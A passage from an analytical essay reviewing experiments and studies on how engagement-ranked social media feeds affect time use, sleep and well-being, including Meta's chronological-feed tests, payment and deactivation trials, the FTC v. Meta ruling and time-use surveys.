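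People who used the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after switching to the chronological one, which helps explain why the political effects were one-sided. Someone who has used a ranked feed for years also follows accounts that the ranking helped to choose, so removing the ranking for a few weeks may understate how much engagement it has added. Those accounts can't explain all of the ranking's effect on engagement, because time on Facebook and Instagram fell substantially when Meta switched the ranking off.

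### Engagement and stated preferences

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of whether Twitter's ranking gives people more of what they want. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, hiding the screen so that they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

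A preprint of the study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), reports that people rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than recent tweets. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random recent tweet about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, people rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower, so one of those would be rated higher about 45 times in 100.

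People reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, after reading the algorithm's tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected the tweets to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, reasoning that platforms want users to come back. The algorithm also selected more tweets expressing hostility toward the other political side.

Overall, engagement ranking was slightly better than a chronological feed at giving people what they said they wanted, which counts against the claim that it works only by exploiting impulses. But the advantage disappeared on the topic where anger is most useful for getting a response. The researchers also built a third timeline from the tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and partisan hostility but may have shown people more opinions they already agreed with.

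No one used this third timeline as a live feed, so its effect on how much time users spend is unknown. Like YouTube's star ratings, the survey question also doesn't account for the value of users' time.

### Quality signals over weeks and years

Platforms have a commercial reason to look beyond immediate engagement, because users who tire of a feed may leave. Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms, universities and a research institute. They define retention as measures of people's active choice to use a platform, such as the number of daily users or sessions. Participants generally believed that ranking partly on quality increases retention, even when it lowers engagement at first. Outsiders can't check much of what the participants reported, but two company experiments have become public.

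YouTube lowered the scores of videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-like. After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5 percent. After three months, it was higher than in the control group.

Facebook tested the opposite change, removing some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. The largest effects came from terms that penalized clickbait and pages built mainly to show ads. After a month, users in this group saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than users whose ranking still included the quality terms.

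Companies usually test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. After a test that short, YouTube would probably have rejected its change, and Facebook would probably have approved removing its quality terms. But longer experiments are expensive, and a company can't run one for every possible set of weights. Data from ordinary use are cheaper, but people who comment a lot may return more often because they already liked the app, so it's hard to tell from these data which weights bring people back.

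Two cases can't establish how often improving a feed's quality benefits the company, because companies have less reason to publicize changes that permanently lose them users. In both cases, the company eventually benefited through increased activity. Removing clickbait improves the time people spend in the feed, but it doesn't free up time for sleep, and it may leave less if the better feed attracts more use.

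Surveys about individual posts could come closer to measuring opportunity cost. Some platforms ask whether a post was "worth your time", and five of the seven at the workshop used surveys of this type. Platforms such as YouTube also predict the answers of users they have not surveyed. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions explained only about 4 percent of the variation. Several participants said that "worth your time" was a low bar. The question also covers a single post, so it does not account for the length of the session.

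### Whether retention covers the omitted goods

If losing sleep drives people away from an app, a company that wants to keep its users has some reason to care about their sleep, even if it never measures sleep. A five-minute visit and a three-hour visit also count the same toward daily users, so that metric rewards long sessions less directly than watch time does.

To see how far this protection goes, suppose an app has 1,000 users, and the value they get from a visit is spread evenly between 0 and 10 units. The company adds unwanted videos to the feed, which lowers the value of each visit by 1 unit. Visits now have negative value for about 100 users, who leave. Retention falls by 10 percent, so the company reverses the change, which also benefits the 900 users who had stayed. In this case, a company that cared only about retention would act in the interest of all its users.

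Suppose that a different change takes 5 units from each of the 100 users who value the app most, and nothing from anyone else. They still get at least 4 units from a visit, so they stay. Retention doesn't change, and the company has no sign that anything is wrong. This may be the more realistic case if the people who lose the most time to self-control problems are also the least likely to leave. Allcott and colleagues found that those problems were concentrated in a minority of users.

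Both cases assume that people know what they lose by visiting. Someone who has slept badly for months may blame work, and someone who has drifted away from friends may not connect this with an app. A feed can also improve its retention by building a habit that people would prefer not to have.

The bedtime campaign shows the limits of optimizing for retention. A company that judged the campaign by activity two months later would have found more use between 1 and 5 a.m. and counted this as a success. Optimizing for retention accounts for goods left out of the objective only to the extent that users notice losing them, blame the app and use it less. This is better than ignoring those goods, but it protects users most against clickbait and other annoyances they recognize quickly, and much less against lost sleep.

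### Trials that measured feelings as well as use

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes two experiments that measured how people felt and how often they used the feed. In one, people saw fewer posts expressing hostility toward political opponents, and in the other they saw more. With fewer such posts, ratings of anger while using the feed fell by about 5 points and ratings of sadness by almost 4. With more, both rose by similar amounts. Calm and excitement did not change, and the effects were no longer significant after the experiment.

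Neither experiment had a significant effect on the number of daily sessions. People who saw fewer hostile posts averaged 1.49 sessions, against 1.53 in their control group, and people who saw more averaged 1.53, against 1.65. So a platform may be able to make its users less angry without losing many visits. But the second difference, a drop of 7 percent, is more than three times the change in total use that Luo and colleagues detected with 200,000 people, and the experiment could not distinguish it from chance. Sessions also vary in length, so the time people spend can change even if the number of sessions doesn't.

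Changes to ranking have seldom had a measurable effect on general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that the effects are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had its new ranking for social interactions and those who had kept the old ranking for six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2 percent, but general well-being did not change.

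These results make it unlikely that an ordinary ranking change has a large effect on the average user within months. They are much less informative about the small losses of time that the argument concerns. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut back, 56 fewer minutes a day improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. If the benefit were proportional to the time saved, the six minutes in the Facebook example would improve the index by about 0.01 standard deviations. A study would need roughly 160,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. A study with a few thousand participants would almost always find no effect, even if one existed.

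Averages can also hide harm to a minority, as in the example of the 1,000 teenagers. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they often saw large differences by country, age or how heavily people used the product, while others said such differences were fairly rare. One participant advised that "a narrow scope works". For instance, a platform can reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers much more easily than it can raise general well-being. For displacement, this suggests asking people how they slept last night before asking how satisfied they are with life.

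### What a test inside one app cannot see

The chronological feed reduced users' time on Facebook by six minutes a day, but Meta could not tell from Facebook's logs whether they spent those minutes on TikTok or went to bed earlier. Meta also owns Instagram, so it could follow some people between the two apps, but it could not see the time they spent on TikTok, watching television or talking with someone at home.

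The same problem affects increases in use. The app's log shows that someone swiping through videos at two in the morning is awake, but not whether they would have been asleep without the campaign. They might have been working a night shift or watching a rival's videos. The extra late-night use in China is a reason to suspect that people lost sleep, but Luo and colleagues would have needed data from outside the app to confirm it.

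Phone monitoring solves part of the problem. In the experiment behind *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, participants let a researcher track how they divided their time among apps and shut off their access to Instagram or YouTube. The tracking can measure how much time moves to other apps and how much leaves the phone. But removing an app frees all the time someone spent on it, including time they would have spent there without the ranking. The minutes that ranking adds late in the evening may come from sleep, even if most of the person's other minutes on the app come from television. To find out what the added minutes replace, a study would have to randomize the ranking while monitoring participants' sleep and all their phone use.

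Even such a study would change only one app and leave the others as they were. If Facebook alone becomes less engaging, its users can move to a competitor that still ranks for engagement. If a law changed every feed at once, competitors would be less attractive, and users might spend more of the freed time offline. Cunningham and colleagues point out that chronological-feed experiments also measure only the effect on the viewer, not the effects on peers or on the people who make the content. A student who puts down the phone while their friends are still scrolling may have nobody to talk to, but if all of them had a less engaging feed, they might spend some of that time together.

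## Experiments that take time away from the apps

Researchers who can't change a feed can still reduce the time people spend on it. They pay people to use an app less, block the app for them, or ask them to deactivate their accounts, and compare them with a control group that carries on as before. They measure how people use the freed time and whether they feel better.

### Computing a diversion ratio

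The diversion ratio from an app to another activity is the time the activity gains divided by the time the app loses. Suppose researchers pay a randomly chosen group to use a feed less, and that group and a control group spend their days as follows, in minutes.

| Activity | Control group | Paid group | Difference | Diversion ratio | Size-adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 60 | 20 | −40 | | |
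| Other apps | 120 | 140 | +20 | 0.50 | 5.8 |
| Television | 100 | 108 | +8 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Sleep | 440 | 448 | +8 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Everything else | 720 | 724 | +4 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

The paid group freed 40 minutes and slept 8 minutes longer, so the diversion ratio to sleep is 8 ÷ 40, or 0.20. The last column divides this ratio by sleep's share of the control group's time outside the feed. That share is 440 of 1,380 minutes, or 32 percent, so the size-adjusted ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.6.

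Television and sleep each gain eight minutes, but television's size-adjusted ratio is more than four times as high. The plain ratio is the right measure of how much sleep a feed displaces. The size-adjusted ratio is more useful for finding an app's closest rivals, because it identifies the activities that gain more than people's existing habits would predict.

### Paying people to use Facebook and Instagram less

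Goodman and colleagues recruited American adults in May 2023 for two experiments, one with 3,500 Facebook users and one with 2,768 Instagram users. The recruitment materials didn't mention either platform. Everyone had an Android phone and installed a monitor that recorded the time they spent on each app.

For four weeks in June, half the people in each experiment earned $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, up to $125 a week. Each person's baseline was their average daily use in their heaviest recent week, rounded up to the next quarter of an hour. Someone who averaged 35 minutes a day that week had a baseline of 45 minutes and earned $7 a week for every 15 minutes a day below it. The control group received a fixed $15 to $25 a week for sharing data.

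Facebook use in the paid group fell from about 70 minutes a day to about 30. In the control group it rose by about 10 minutes, perhaps because a daily dashboard made people more aware of the app or because they had underestimated their use. Comparing the paid group only with its own past use would not have accounted for this increase. Over the last three weeks, once use had settled, the payments reduced Facebook use by 56 minutes a day and Instagram use by 35, relative to the control groups.

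| Where the time went | From Facebook: minutes | From Facebook: share | From Instagram: minutes | From Instagram: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the phone | 22.0 | 39% | 10.3 | 29% |
| Games | 8.1 | 14% | 1.0 | 3% |
| Web browsers | 5.3 | 10% | 6.5 | 18% |
| YouTube | 4.7 | 8% | 6.7 | 19% |
| Meta's other app (Instagram or Facebook) | 2.8 | 5% | 4.7 | 13% |
| TikTok | 2.6 | 5% | 3.7 | 10% |
| Snapchat | 0.4 | 1% | 0.8 | 2% |
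| All other apps | 10.0 | 18% | 1.6 | 5% |

The estimates of the offline shares are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 21 to 58 percent for Facebook and zero to 59 percent for Instagram. The data therefore can't establish that the share is larger for Facebook than for Instagram.

The offline figure is also a remainder, which Goodman and colleagues calculated by subtracting phone use from 24 hours. *Time Based Competition Defines Digital Markets*, a Becker Friedman Institute research brief on the paper, lists sleep, work and socializing among the offline activities that gained time. But the monitor recorded none of these, and the remainder also includes time on televisions, laptops and tablets. Participants couldn't earn money by moving Facebook to a laptop, because the payments were based on Meta's records of their activity on all devices. They could, however, watch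 YouTube on a television, and that time would have counted as offline. The 39 percent is therefore an estimate of the most that sleep, socializing and other activities away from screens could have gained in total.

The participants differed from Facebook's users as a whole. Women made up 79 percent of the Facebook sample, for example, and people over 55 only 14 percent. Goodman and colleagues used Meta's internal data to give underrepresented groups more weight. The weighting matters most for people who use both platforms, because they were overrepresented and switch between them more readily. Without it, the estimated share of Instagram time going to Facebook would be 21 percent instead of 13. The monitor couldn't track other apps on iPhones, but in a pilot with 756 Android users and 641 iPhone users, both groups cut back by similar amounts when paid.

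### How well Becker's theory fits

Goodman and colleagues derive two predictions from Becker's theory. The first is that freed time should go mainly to activities that already fill much of the day. The second is that activities should gain more time if they have a higher time intensity, which is the share of an activity's full price that consists of time. People who leave Facebook have more time for everything else, so an hour becomes less valuable to them. This lowers the full price of time-intensive activities relative to others.

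The results fit the prediction about existing habits well. Games took up more of the time freed from Facebook than any other kind of app, but participants already played for about 74 minutes a day, so their playing time rose by only 11 percent. Time off the phone rose by 22 minutes, or 2 percent. Instagram use rose by less than three minutes, an increase of 40 percent.

The evidence on time intensity is weaker. In the Facebook experiment, TikTok use rose by 27 percent and YouTube use by 21 percent. Goodman and colleagues attribute these increases mainly to time intensity because they regard the two apps as quite different from Facebook. But they did not measure time intensity directly, and Facebook also has many short videos, so people may have turned to TikTok because it offered more of what they had been watching. Gaming also grew much less, even though many games are free and take up just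 as much time.

Another experiment began at Meta in 2013 and is still running. Meta shows no ads to a random group of users, about 2.2 million on Facebook and 3.8 million on Instagram. Ads reduce average use by two minutes a day on Facebook, or 9 percent, and by about half a minute on Instagram, or 4 percent. In the model, people reallocate their time in the same proportions whether payments or ads lead them to use an app less, since both make each minute on the app less attractive by a fixed amount. The data can't confirm this, because the monitor tracked where the time went only for people in the payment experiments.

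### The same experiment in *FTC v. Meta*

In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta did not hold an illegal monopoly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had argued that Facebook and Instagram competed in a narrow market for keeping up with friends and family, where Snapchat was their main rival. Boasberg relied heavily on an experiment by the economist John List, which he called "the single best evidence of what consumers consider alternatives to Meta's apps".

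This is the payment experiment that Goodman and colleagues, including List, later published. The court's figure of 6,000 participants is rounded from 6,268, and the $4 rate and the four weeks also match. Compass Lexecon's *Meta Prevails in Landmark Antitrust Suit* (2025), an account by the consulting firm that Meta's lawyers hired, names four of List's coauthors on the paper as leaders of the team that supported him. The paper therefore can't count as independent confirmation of what the court heard.

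The Becker Friedman Institute writes that Meta commissioned the experiment, although Meta did not fund the paper. Both can be true if Meta paid for the experiment during the lawsuit and the economists later wrote the paper without Meta's money. Goodman and colleagues registered the trial in January 2026, two and a half years after it ended, so the registration could not commit them to an analysis in advance.

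Meta had an interest in the results, since time that went to YouTube, games or sleep supported its case for a broad market. This is a reason for caution about the offline share. But the assignment was random, the monitor recorded time automatically, and the FTC's economists had a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

Boasberg concluded that when Facebook and Instagram become more costly, users turn to TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, and that no other app stands out. This conclusion is based on figures that List adjusted for app size, dividing each app's share of the diverted time by its share of people's earlier use. For Facebook users, the ratios were 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat, with no other app much above 1. In the paper's unadjusted figures, games gained about three times as many minutes from Facebook as TikTok did, and Snapchat gained almost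 none.

The published data reproduce these ratios closely if the calculation leaves out offline time.

| Activity | Minutes a day before | Minutes gained | Share of the phone time gained | Share of earlier phone time, without Facebook | Size-adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 6.9 | 2.8 | 8.3% | 2.0% | 4.0 |
| TikTok | 9.4 | 2.6 | 7.7% | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| YouTube | 22.9 | 4.7 | 13.9% | 6.8% | 2.0 |
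| Snapchat | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.8 |
| Games | 74.4 | 8.1 | 23.8% | 22.1% | 1.1 |
| Web browsers | 62.4 | 5.3 | 15.7% | 18.6% | 0.8 |

If the calculation covers the whole day instead, time off the phone has a ratio of about 0.5, because it gained 39 percent of the freed time but already made up about 75 percent of the day outside Facebook. It gained more of the freed time than anything else did, but it was one of the weaker substitutes relative to its size.

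Mulock argues in the online publication *ProMarket* that the court confused displacement with substitution. Suppose someone who exercises for two hours a day adopts a puppy and now has only one hour for the gym. The puppy has displaced gym time, but higher gym fees wouldn't make the owner spend more time with the puppy, so the puppy doesn't limit what the gym can charge. Similarly, Meta might have power over people who want to see their friends' posts, even if they would otherwise be watching television.

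This is a serious objection to using the experiment to define a market, but it does not weaken the experiment as evidence about lost time. Time taken from another activity, such as exercise, is lost whether or not an economist would call that activity a substitute for the apps. Mulock adds that the largest share of the minutes went to activities off the device, which he regards as a sign that Meta's apps have no close replacement. For the argument about omitted goods, the same figure means that a good part of the time people spend on Facebook is taken from activities that don't involve a phone.

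### Blocking Instagram or YouTube

Blocking an app takes away all of a person's time on it, including time they wouldn't give up for $4 an hour. In *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2025) used parental-control software to block Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones. He found that participants shifted their time to several kinds of apps, with a substantial amount also going to nondigital activities.

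*Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, a 2023 version of the work, describes the main experiment, run in spring 2021 with 374 people, most of them from university research pools. Aridor blocked YouTube for 127 of them and Instagram for 124, for either one or two weeks, and blocked neither app for the other 123. Participants knew they might lose access to a nonessential app but learned which one only two hours beforehand, so they had little time to prepare. He combined some of the results with those of a smaller experiment from 2020.

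People who lost access to YouTube spent about 44 fewer minutes a day on it. Their total phone use fell by an estimated 51 minutes, with a margin of error of about 22 minutes, so it may have fallen by more than their YouTube use did. People who lost access to Instagram spent about 23 fewer minutes on it and 16 fewer minutes on their phones, which would mean that around 70 percent of the freed time went offline. But the margin of error for the 16-minute estimate ranges from a small increase in phone use to a drop of 34 minutes. Kellogg Insight's *If Your Favorite App Disappeared, How Would You Spend That Time?* (2023) summarizes an earlier analysis that estimated the reductions at 27 minutes for Instagram and 44 for YouTube.

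Most participants also installed a browser extension that recorded their computer use, and it showed only a small increase in use of the blocked app on computers. So the missing time probably didn't simply move to computers, a possibility that Goodman and colleagues could not check. Neither study measured television viewing.

Both of Aridor's offline estimates are well above the 29 and 39 percent from the payment experiments. Chance could explain much of the gap for Instagram. The populations also differed. Aridor's participants were 26 on average, and a student who loses YouTube without warning may not have another app ready. Aridor found that those who lost YouTube spent more time on newly installed apps, perhaps because they were still looking for a replacement. With a longer block, they might therefore have spent more of the freed time on their phones. However, Kellogg Insight reports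 that people blocked for two weeks reduced their phone use more than those blocked for one, which suggests that some had begun to lose the habit.

### Whether people feel better without Facebook or Instagram

Goodman and colleagues estimated Facebook's daily value from how people responded to the payment, without measuring mood or sleep. A payment of $4 an hour, or about 6.7 cents a minute, reduced use by 56 minutes a day. If use falls in a straight line as the price rises, someone who spends 75 minutes a day on Facebook would stop at about 9 cents a minute. The benefit is the area of the triangle under that line, half of 75 minutes times 9 cents, or $3.37 a day. This estimate relies on revealed preference, which deactivation trials avoid by asking people how they feel.

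In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues describe a trial from the weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They recruited 2,743 Facebook users through ads on the platform and asked how much each would have to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. They then randomized the 61 percent who asked for less than $102 and paid those in the treatment group $102 to deactivate. More than 90 percent of that group complied.

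Deactivation freed about an hour a day. Participants reported spending less time on other social media and other websites too, and more time with friends and family and watching television alone. By their own account, all of the freed hour went offline. People are poor judges of how long they spend online, so these reports deserve less weight than a phone monitor's records, but a monitor could not have shown what participants did offline.

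Deactivating Facebook improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, as happiness and life satisfaction rose and depression and anxiety fell. If scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the deactivation group would score above a random person from the control group about 53 times in 100. The effect on mood, measured through short daily text messages, was positive but not statistically significant. The deactivation group also knew less about the news. Weeks after the trial, it was still using Facebook about a fifth less than the control group.

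Academic researchers working with Meta then ran a much larger trial before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid the treatment group $150 to deactivate for six weeks and the control group $25 to deactivate for only the first week. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues reported that deactivation improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

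The Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. The researchers describe this breakdown as exploratory, and a pattern found by comparing many groups may be due to chance. The trial had enough participants to make a large average effect very unlikely, at least in those weeks. But both deactivation trials took place just before elections, when feeds were unusually full of politics, and people may have felt better because they were no longer seeing political arguments.

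Neither trial had sleep among its main outcomes. They show that deactivating slightly improves mood on average, but they can't show whether the improvement came from the time people got back or from the posts they no longer saw.

### Blocking the mobile internet

Noah Castelo, Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues measured sleep in a trial reported in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025). The 467 participants agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, but could still call, text and go online with a computer. One group started immediately, while the other started two weeks later and served as the control group until then.

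In the group that started immediately, average phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Participants reported sleeping about 15 minutes longer and spending more time socializing in person, exercising and being outdoors. Well-being and mental health each improved by about half a standard deviation, and performance on a test of sustained attention by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With an improvement of half a standard deviation, a random person from the treated group would score better than a random person from the control group about 64% of the time.

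A quarter of an hour of extra sleep out of 153 freed minutes gives a rough diversion ratio of about 0.10, so nine-tenths of the time went to something other than sleep. However, this ratio is for the whole mobile internet, and the sleep was self-reported.

The effects on mood are many times larger than in the deactivation trials, and the extra time saved explains only part of the difference. If the 0.09 standard deviations from an hour without Facebook grew in proportion to the time saved, 153 minutes would give about 0.23. Losing every app may help more because there is no other feed to turn to. But people willing to give up the mobile internet for two weeks probably expected to benefit, and this may have influenced their answers. Only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days, so the trial is also weak evidence of how the average person would cope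 with a block.

Castelo and colleagues also report that 91 percent of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes: well-being, mental health or attention. That is only slightly more than the roughly 88 percent expected if each score had moved up or down at random, independently of the others.

The researchers estimated that part of the benefit came from changes in how people spent their time, including sleep and socializing. This is the most direct support from these trials for the claim that phones do harm by displacing other valuable uses of time. It is weaker evidence than the overall effect because the researchers randomly assigned the block, but not how much people slept or socialized. Someone whose mood improved for another reason may have slept better and seen more friends as a result.

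### Trials that found no benefit

Some trials have found no improvement. Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2022) limited a group of students to ten minutes of social media a day and tracked their digital activities over three quarters of an academic year. They found no significant effect on well-being or grades. The students had replaced social media with instant messaging and spent as much time on their devices as before. The trial therefore couldn't show whether more time offline helps, though it does show that limiting one kind of app may do nothing for sleep.

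*The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), by Laura Lemahieu and colleagues, combined ten studies with 4,674 participants and found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. Longer breaks did not work better than shorter ones. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments found an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed very short breaks, which may cause something like withdrawal, with longer ones that tended to help. Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues (2025) pooled trials that restricted social media, including partial limits, and did find a small improvement in well-being.

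These results conflict less than they appear to. Even if all 4,674 people in Lemahieu and colleagues' analysis had taken part in one trial, split evenly between two groups, a simple comparison would have had only about a 50 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The real studies varied in length, in who took part and in what participants gave up, which makes a small effect even harder to detect. The meta-analyses are evidence against the idea that a typical person feels much better after a break, but they can't rule out the small improvement in the 2020 trial, which had more than seven times as many participants as Lemahieu and colleagues' analysis.

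### What participants know and what their friends do

Participants know when an app has been taken away, and this can affect how they report their mood. Some may report feeling better because they expect to, an objection Meta raised about Project Mercury. Others may miss the app and feel worse. The 2020 trial reduced this problem by having the control group also deactivate for a week, but its members still knew they were back on the platform. Records of phone use are less vulnerable than reports of mood, though people who know researchers are watching may still spend their time differently.

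In all these trials, the participants' friends stayed online. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues argue in a Hamilton Project policy brief that nonusers feel pressure to join because others are on the apps. A trial that removes one person at a time exposes that person to this pressure, so it may underestimate how well people would do if everyone cut back together.

Where the time goes could also change. *Market Definition in the Attention Economy* points out that if a whole group of friends lost an app, they would probably agree on another one to meet on, which would increase diversion to other apps. Goodman and colleagues cite an internal Meta estimate that a change in the number of ads affects total time on Facebook 50 percent more when it applies to everyone than tests on individuals suggest. By that estimate, a change that reduced use by two minutes a day in a test would reduce it by about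 three minutes if it applied to all users.

The trials are also short compared with the habits they interrupt. Goodman and colleagues found no sign that people postponed their Facebook use until the payments ended, so the results fairly reflect what people did during those four weeks. A month is not enough to rebuild a friendship or take up a sport, and it may be too short to detect the benefits of better sleep. Sudden relief can also fade, and the trials would then overstate the lasting improvement.

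### Removing an app and removing its ranking

Someone who deactivates Facebook loses its groups, event invitations and photos from relatives along with its ranking system. If deactivation leaves people's mood unchanged, the ranking may still be harmful, because losing the rest of the app could hide the benefit of escaping the ranking. If their mood improves, the cause may be something that a chronological feed would also have, such as comparison with better-looking friends.

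The minutes that ranking adds to an app can also displace different activities than the rest of the time spent on it. Suppose a woman spends 70 minutes a day on an app and would spend 60 if it showed posts in order of time. Of those 60 minutes, 6 would otherwise go to sleep, and most of the rest to television and waiting for buses. The 10 minutes that ranking adds come late at night, and 5 of them replace sleep. If researchers block the app, she sleeps 11 minutes longer, and they calculate a diversion ratio to sleep of 11 ÷ 70, or 0.16. The ratio for the minutes that ranking adds is 0.50. The error could just as easily run the other way. If ranking mainly lengthened her sessions on the bus, and she would have checked on her friends at midnight with any feed, blocking the app would overstate the share of the added minutes that came from sleep.

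Paying people to use an app less comes somewhat closer to removing the minutes that ranking adds, because people can choose which minutes to give up and are likely to start with those they value least. But those may not be the minutes that ranking adds. A person with a self-control problem might be paid to give up 40 dull minutes in the afternoon and still scroll at midnight, when the next video is hardest to resist.

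Goodman and colleagues prove that diversion ratios stay the same when a payment is replaced by a change in ads, but the result does not extend to improvements in the feed itself. A better feed makes a minute more enjoyable instead of cheaper, and it may do so more at some hours than at others. If the ratio for Facebook still held, people would have spent about two and a half of the six minutes a day they gave up when Meta switched off their feed ranking on activities away from the phone. At Castelo and colleagues' ratio of 0.10, they would have slept a little over half a minute more a day on average, but someone who gave up only minutes after midnight could have gained many times as much sleep.

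## Time diaries, phone logs and natural experiments

A time diary covers all 24 hours, so it shows whether someone was sleeping or watching television, which a phone monitor can't. Interviewers for the American Time Use Survey ask roughly 13,000 people a year to account for everything they did the day before. *What Are We Not Doing When We Are Online?* (Wallsten, 2015) uses about 124,000 of these diaries from 2003 to 2011 to estimate what people do less of when they spend more of their leisure time online.

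He used the survey's category of computer use for leisure, which leaves out email and games. The survey counts online video as television, so the category mostly covers social networks, web portals and search. In 2011 the average was only 13 minutes a day, because most people reported none. Those who reported any spent about 100 minutes.

### How the minutes add up

Wallsten ran 18 regressions, one for each major type of activity in the survey. Each regression compares people who are similar in age, sex, income, education, occupation and several other respects. The coefficient is the change in minutes spent on the activity for each extra minute of online leisure.

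| Activity | Change per minute online | Change per 100 minutes online |
|---|---|---|
| Other leisure | −0.293 | −29 |
| Work | −0.268 | −27 |
| Sleep and other personal care | −0.121 | −12 |
| Travel | −0.097 | −10 |
| Household activities | −0.067 | −7 |
| Education | −0.057 | −6 |
| Sports | −0.040 | −4 |
| The other 11 categories | −0.114 | −11 |

Television and film account for 12 of the 29 minutes of other leisure, and socializing for about 5. Both Wallsten and the Bureau of Labor Statistics describe the 12 minutes of personal care as sleep, but that category also covers washing and dressing.

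The 18 activities and online leisure together fill the day, so the 18 coefficients must add up to exactly −1 if all the regressions use the same people and controls. The published coefficients add up to about −1.06, and rounding is far too small to explain the difference. Travel may explain part of it, because its coefficient is −0.097 for the whole sample but only −0.064 for men and −0.055 for women, and it is smaller than −0.097 in size for every age and income group. The discrepancy is about six minutes per 100 minutes of online leisure, which is too small to change the overall pattern.

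Which activities lose time depends on what people have to give up. Among 15- to 19-year-olds, 100 minutes online are associated with 30 fewer minutes of education and only 9 fewer of work. Among people in their thirties, they are associated with about 38 fewer minutes of work and 8 or fewer of education.

### What the correlations leave open

Wallsten points out that these are correlations, and that people with insomnia may go online because they can't sleep. Suppose a good sleeper gets eight hours and never goes online, while an insomniac gets six and spends the other two hours online and watching television, one hour each. Comparing the two gives coefficients of −2 for sleep and +1 for television. These add up to −1, as they should, even though going online didn't reduce anyone's sleep, so adding up the coefficients can check the arithmetic but can't establish cause.

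The coefficient for work is especially doubtful. Someone who takes a Tuesday off has eight more hours for everything, including the internet, and controls for employment status and the day of the week don't account for a single day off. If being online takes less time from work than the coefficient suggests, it must take more from something else. If working hours are held fixed and the other coefficients are scaled up in proportion, 100 minutes online would take about 15 minutes from sleep and personal care instead of 12.

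Each person described only one day, so nobody can see how the same person's day changed as they went online more. The economist Chris Forman noted in a published comment that the estimates come from comparing different people.

The survey also records only the main activity at any moment, so an hour of scrolling in front of the television may appear as an hour of television. It therefore can't show that people combine online and offline leisure, although in an earlier version of the work, *What Are We Not Doing When We're Online?*, Wallsten took the small coefficient for other leisure as a sign that they do. The 2015 chapter instead traced the remaining minutes to work, sleep and other activities. The coding matters even more for today's feeds, because an evening of TikTok would probably count as television under the same rules.

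National averages are an even weaker guide. *South Koreans are sleeping less, spending more time on screen* (Song, 2025) reported that South Koreans slept an average of 8 hours and 4 minutes in 2024, 8 minutes less than in 2019. This was the first decline since the country's time-use surveys began in 1999, and it came as people spent more of their free time on screens. But average sleep had risen by 25 minutes between 1999 and 2019, while broadband and smartphones spread through the country, so any explanation that blames phones for the recent decline also has to account for the earlier rise.

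### Sleep in phone records

Phone logs record the same person's activity over time and don't rely on memory. *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep* (Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan, 2026) tracked the phone activity of nearly 7,000 consenting Americans from before they adopted TikTok until after. It used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group being studied over the same period. This removes the effects of seasons, holidays and anything else that affects both groups equally.

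The researchers counted each person's longest daily stretch with the screen off as sleep. Foster School of Business' *We've Long Suspected TikTok Was Stealing Our Sleep. Now There's Proof* reports that this measure shifted as expected on weekends, on election night in 2020 and when the clocks changed.

The effects appeared only in heavy users, the roughly one in ten adopters who spent more than 30 minutes a day on TikTok. Their total screen time rose by 221 minutes a week, even though they used other social media and games less. They put their phones down for the night about 12 minutes later but made up for some of this in the morning. Their estimated sleep fell by 35 minutes a week, or 5 minutes a night.

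About 16 of every 100 minutes of added screen time therefore came out of sleep. The share for TikTok time must be smaller, since some of that time replaced time on other apps. If the other nine-tenths of adopters lost no sleep, the average loss across all adopters was half a minute a night.

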